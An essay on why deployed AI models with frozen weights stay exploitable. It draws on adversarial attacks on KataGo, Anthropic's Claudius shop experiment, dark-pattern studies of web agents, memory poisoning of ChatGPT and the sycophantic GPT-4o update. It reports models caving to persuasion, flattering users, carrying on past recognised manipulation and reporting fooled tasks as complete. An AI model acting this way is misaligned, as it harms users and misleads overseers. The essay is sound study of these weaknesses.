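People can learn from being exploited, even when governments are slow to act. A shopper who has paid for one unwanted subscription may read the next free offer more carefully. Most AI models can't learn this way. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developers adjust during training and then usually freeze. Once the weights are frozen, the model doesn't change with experience. It can't even habituate from one conversation to the next, so a trick that works on it today will work on it and every copy of it tomorrow.

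Suppose a swindle works on one shopkeeper in 20, and a swindler tries it once a day in each of 200 shops. About ten human shopkeepers fall for it, and if each catches on after two losses, the total is 20. If copies of one frozen model run all the shops instead, with the same one-in-20 chance that the swindle works on that model, probably nobody loses anything. But if it works, all 200 shops lose every day, which makes 6,000 losses in a month. The average over both possibilities is 300 losses. If the developer fixed the model after two days, the average would be 20, the same as for people. A frozen model's disadvantage therefore depends on how quickly somebody notices and fixes the problem.

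### The comparison with evolution

Writers on AI risk argue about whether human drives tell us anything about trained models. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection favoured only reproduction, yet people use condoms. They expect training to fail similarly, producing a model that behaves well until it has options it didn't have in training. They conclude that current methods can't make a very capable AI safe.

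Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between evolution and AI training. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. Pope argues that human abilities jumped for a reason specific to evolution. Each generation of animals goes through billions of steps of learning, and nearly all of that learning is lost when they die. Culture allowed humans to pass on what they learned. AI training already keeps what the model learns, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump. He also argues that evolution couldn't select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas developers who see a model misbehave can train it not to.

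A deployed model's weights are frozen, which complicates both positions. Training may resemble a lifetime of learning, as Pope says, but a deployed model is more like a gull chick with a fixed preference for red rods, except that a developer can retrain it. Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, starts from autonomous learning, in which a system works things out without people supplying the answers. He is mainly worried about future AI that keeps learning this way. If he is right, the ability to learn after deployment would remove the weakness of fixed preferences but create a different danger.

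### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The most thorough experiments on exploiting a trained model involve Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, uses a neural network to judge positions and then searches through possible moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

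In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo and having it learn only from its own moves. They could use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but couldn't see its weights. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game, and won 99.9 per cent of the time when KataGo played without search. The team then added a rule against early passing, and this attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

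The researchers repeated the training against the protected version, and the new attacker learned a different attack. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. Although this attacker loses to amateurs, it won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring.

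KataGo lost about 973 of those 1,000 games and was no harder to beat at the end than at the start. Most people would have become wary of rings after a few defeats. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the game records, then used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the program's creator explains that a rule of thumb for judging whether a group of stones will survive works for ordinary groups but fails when the group forms a loop. Loops are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups and misjudges loops. The chick's reliance on a few features of its parent's bill fails in much the same way. However, KataGo only misjudges loops and isn't drawn to them as the chick is to the rod, so Go is better evidence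 about blind spots than about drives.

### What retraining fixed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits.

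In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Success of earlier attackers | Success of attackers trained against it |
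|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | The original attacker never won | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Usually a few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Every defence worked well against old attacks but failed against new ones. Finding a new attack also took relatively little computing power. The attacker that won 42 per cent of games used about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defender. Another used less than 5 per cent and won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched with 512 visits.

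The defences still made exploitation harder. The attacker that used less compute won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the attack on the December 2023 version succeeded in 27 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, down from 65 per cent at 4,096. But after KataGo's developer added the latest attacks to its training, the team found another ring attack, which won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. They had also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

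A different network design might do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed the two types of network and cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70 to 24 per cent. But they measured this on 24 games played by the original attacker and didn't train a new attacker against their network, which is the test that Tseng's defences failed.

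Wu says that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the problem positions correctly, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings vary in so many ways that some combinations will always be missing from the training data. The network seems to need a great many examples to learn an idea that people can often grasp from a few.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone advantage in each game, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, from the Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026). In the deciding game he avoided complicated fights and built up territory, which is ordinary good play rather than an exploit.

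Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But defending them should be relatively easy, because an attacker can only place stones or pass, while a customer talking to an AI shopkeeper can say anything.

### An AI shopkeeper

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and they talked it into issuing discount codes and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss.

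One employee asked why Claudius gave staff 25 per cent off when 99 per cent of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point, announced a plan to end discount codes, and was offering them again within days. Frozen weights can't fully explain this, because Claudius had a note-taking tool and could have recorded the lesson. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. That willingness is closer to an exploitable drive than KataGo's blind spot is, although the developers had encouraged it on purpose.

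Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which weeks of losses became rare. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. Its quotes then had higher prices and longer waits, but were more realistic.

Supervision by another AI was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after Anthropic added a "CEO" agent to set targets and approve financial decisions. But the CEO approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the CEO. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

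Claudius remained easy to fool. An employee claimed, without evidence, that his part of the company had voted on a name for the CEO, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff had been elected to run the business. Some of the improvement came from employees growing tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic then set up a machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where the reporters were new to the experiment and got plenty of free goods. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, reports losses of more than $1,000.

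### Web agents and dark patterns

People increasingly use AI agents to buy things and fill in forms for them, and these agents meet the same dark patterns as human shoppers. *SusBench* (2025) added realistic dark patterns to 55 consumer websites and gave 313 tasks to five agents. Both the agents and 29 human participants were especially likely to fall for preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, but resisted more obvious manipulation. Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments on people had similar results.

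*DECEPTICON* (2025) found a larger gap between agents and people. Dark patterns succeeded against agents in more than 70 per cent of tasks, compared with 31 per cent for people. The study compared pages containing a dark pattern with copies that had it removed, to separate manipulation from ordinary mistakes. Larger models, and those that reasoned for longer, were more susceptible, perhaps because they were better at following instructions on the page.

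Warnings help agents about as unreliably as they help people. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested six agents, and increasingly specific instructions to avoid dark patterns reduced susceptibility by only about 32 per cent on average. Most agents did worse when they could see an image of the page as well as read its code. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) covered 16 types of dark pattern, and agents sometimes recognized the manipulation but carried on anyway to finish the task. Human supervision helped, but it took up the attention that the agent was supposed to save.

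All these studies date from 2025, and newer models may do better, but sellers can adapt too. A company that wants to manipulate an agent could test thousands of checkout pages on a copy of it, much as Wang's attacker practised against a frozen KataGo. Unlike an A/B test on people, this needs no real customers, who may complain or leave. The copy that shoppers use will respond in the same way as the one tested.

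People can also use agents to find dark patterns. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) had an agent visit 456 websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The agent tried to submit the requests about personal data that privacy law entitles people to make, and recorded any dark patterns it encountered. The researchers also examined when its judgments were unreliable, which matters because an agent fooled by a dark pattern may not report it.

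### Learning after deployment

A model can learn without changing its weights, which is the strongest objection to the argument from frozen weights. In in-context learning, a language model adjusts its behaviour to examples and feedback from earlier in the same conversation. Noah Shinn and colleagues demonstrated a version of this in 2023 with a method called Reflexion. Agents that had failed at a task wrote a note about what went wrong and read it before trying again. They eventually completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, more than agents without notes. But these agents received a signal when they were failing, and a shopkeeper cheated by a polite customer may not get one.

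In-context learning ends with the conversation unless something saves the result. OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in 2024, and Anthropic and Google have added similar ones to their assistants. As of late 2026, these features still usually work by saving text and adding it to later conversations. Each user's memories are generally separate, so what an assistant learns from one person's bad purchase doesn't protect anyone else.

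Updating a model's weights would make a lesson apply more broadly, but it can also make the model forget things it already knows. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, and it lost most of what it had first learned. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues built a language model that wrote its own training material and used it to update its weights. The model learned new facts, but it did worse on earlier ones as the updates accumulated.

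Developers mostly avoid this by retraining centrally and testing the result before release. The cycle can be short. In 2025 the programming company Cursor said it was updating its code-suggestion model several times a day, based on which suggestions users accepted. This kind of continual learning needs a clear signal of success. A user accepting a line of code is an immediate, though imperfect, signal, but it may take weeks for someone to discover that a purchase was a mistake.

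A model that learns from its users can learn the wrong things from them. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users had taught it to post racist messages. Saved memories carry a similar risk. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hostile content on a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, which affected later conversations. In a frozen model without memory, the effects of the attack would have ended with the conversation.

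A model can be exploited without anyone attacking it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse poor decisions. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It could act quickly because it controlled the model centrally, which is also why the fault had reached hundreds of millions of people at once.

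### Developers in the role of institutions

People have schools, courts and regulators to protect them when their own judgment fails. The developer provides much of this protection for a deployed model by watching for failures and correcting them. Unlike any human institution, the developer can change the exploited tendency directly, in every copy it controls. GLP-1 drugs are the closest equivalent for people, but each patient has to take them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, however, can't make users replace the copies they have downloaded.

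The developer also has to find out that something went wrong. Gamblers call helplines and smokers sue, but a model that has been fooled may report that the task is complete, and the person paying for the unwanted subscription might not notice for months. Developers therefore need monitoring to reveal the problems that complaints reveal in human societies. If another copy of the same model does the monitoring, it may miss the same tricks, as the shop's CEO did. Human institutions benefit from differences between people, because someone usually sees through a swindle that fools everyone else.

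Companies that sell shopping agents may have better incentives than tobacco or gambling companies, because they lose customers if their agents waste money. That could change if they also earned commissions from the shops. They also have a reason to keep their models agreeable, since users like agreement even when it serves them badly.

So far, regulators have concentrated on larger dangers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major damage to property. An agent signing its user up for an unwanted trial wouldn't qualify. Consumer law fits better, but legislators wrote it to protect human decisions. Courts will have to decide whether a page that misleads only software has deceived the customer, and whether a customer consents when their agent clicks "accept".
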